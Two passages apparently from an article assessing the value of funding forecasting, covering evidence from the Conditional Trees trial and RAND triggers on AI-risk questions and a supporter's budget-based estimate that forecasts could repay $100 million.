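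He also has an interest in the argument, because the Swift Centre runs the kind of workshops he wants donors to fund instead of platforms and research. He argues from experience and does not compare decisions made with and without the workshops. His claims about questions do agree with independent findings. The Conditional Trees trial found that popular AI questions gave superforecasters almost no information about the long-run risk, and the two RAND triggers became hard to apply as soon as real measurements arrived. In both cases, better questions would have helped more than more accurate answers to the existing ones.

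One supporter of forecasting, who works on a platform for predicting the results of social science studies, suggested adding up the possible benefits. She could think of organisations interested in forecasts whose combined budgets were over $100 billion a year. If forecasts improved the use of that money by even 0.1% for one year, they would repay the whole $100 million. Abramovitch was sceptical of multiplying small percentages by large sums, and the 0.1% is a guess. The supporter also suggested tracking which parts of an organisation's budget are informed by forecasts, and how much the forecasts change the spending. She knew of no randomised trials that tested this and was working on one.
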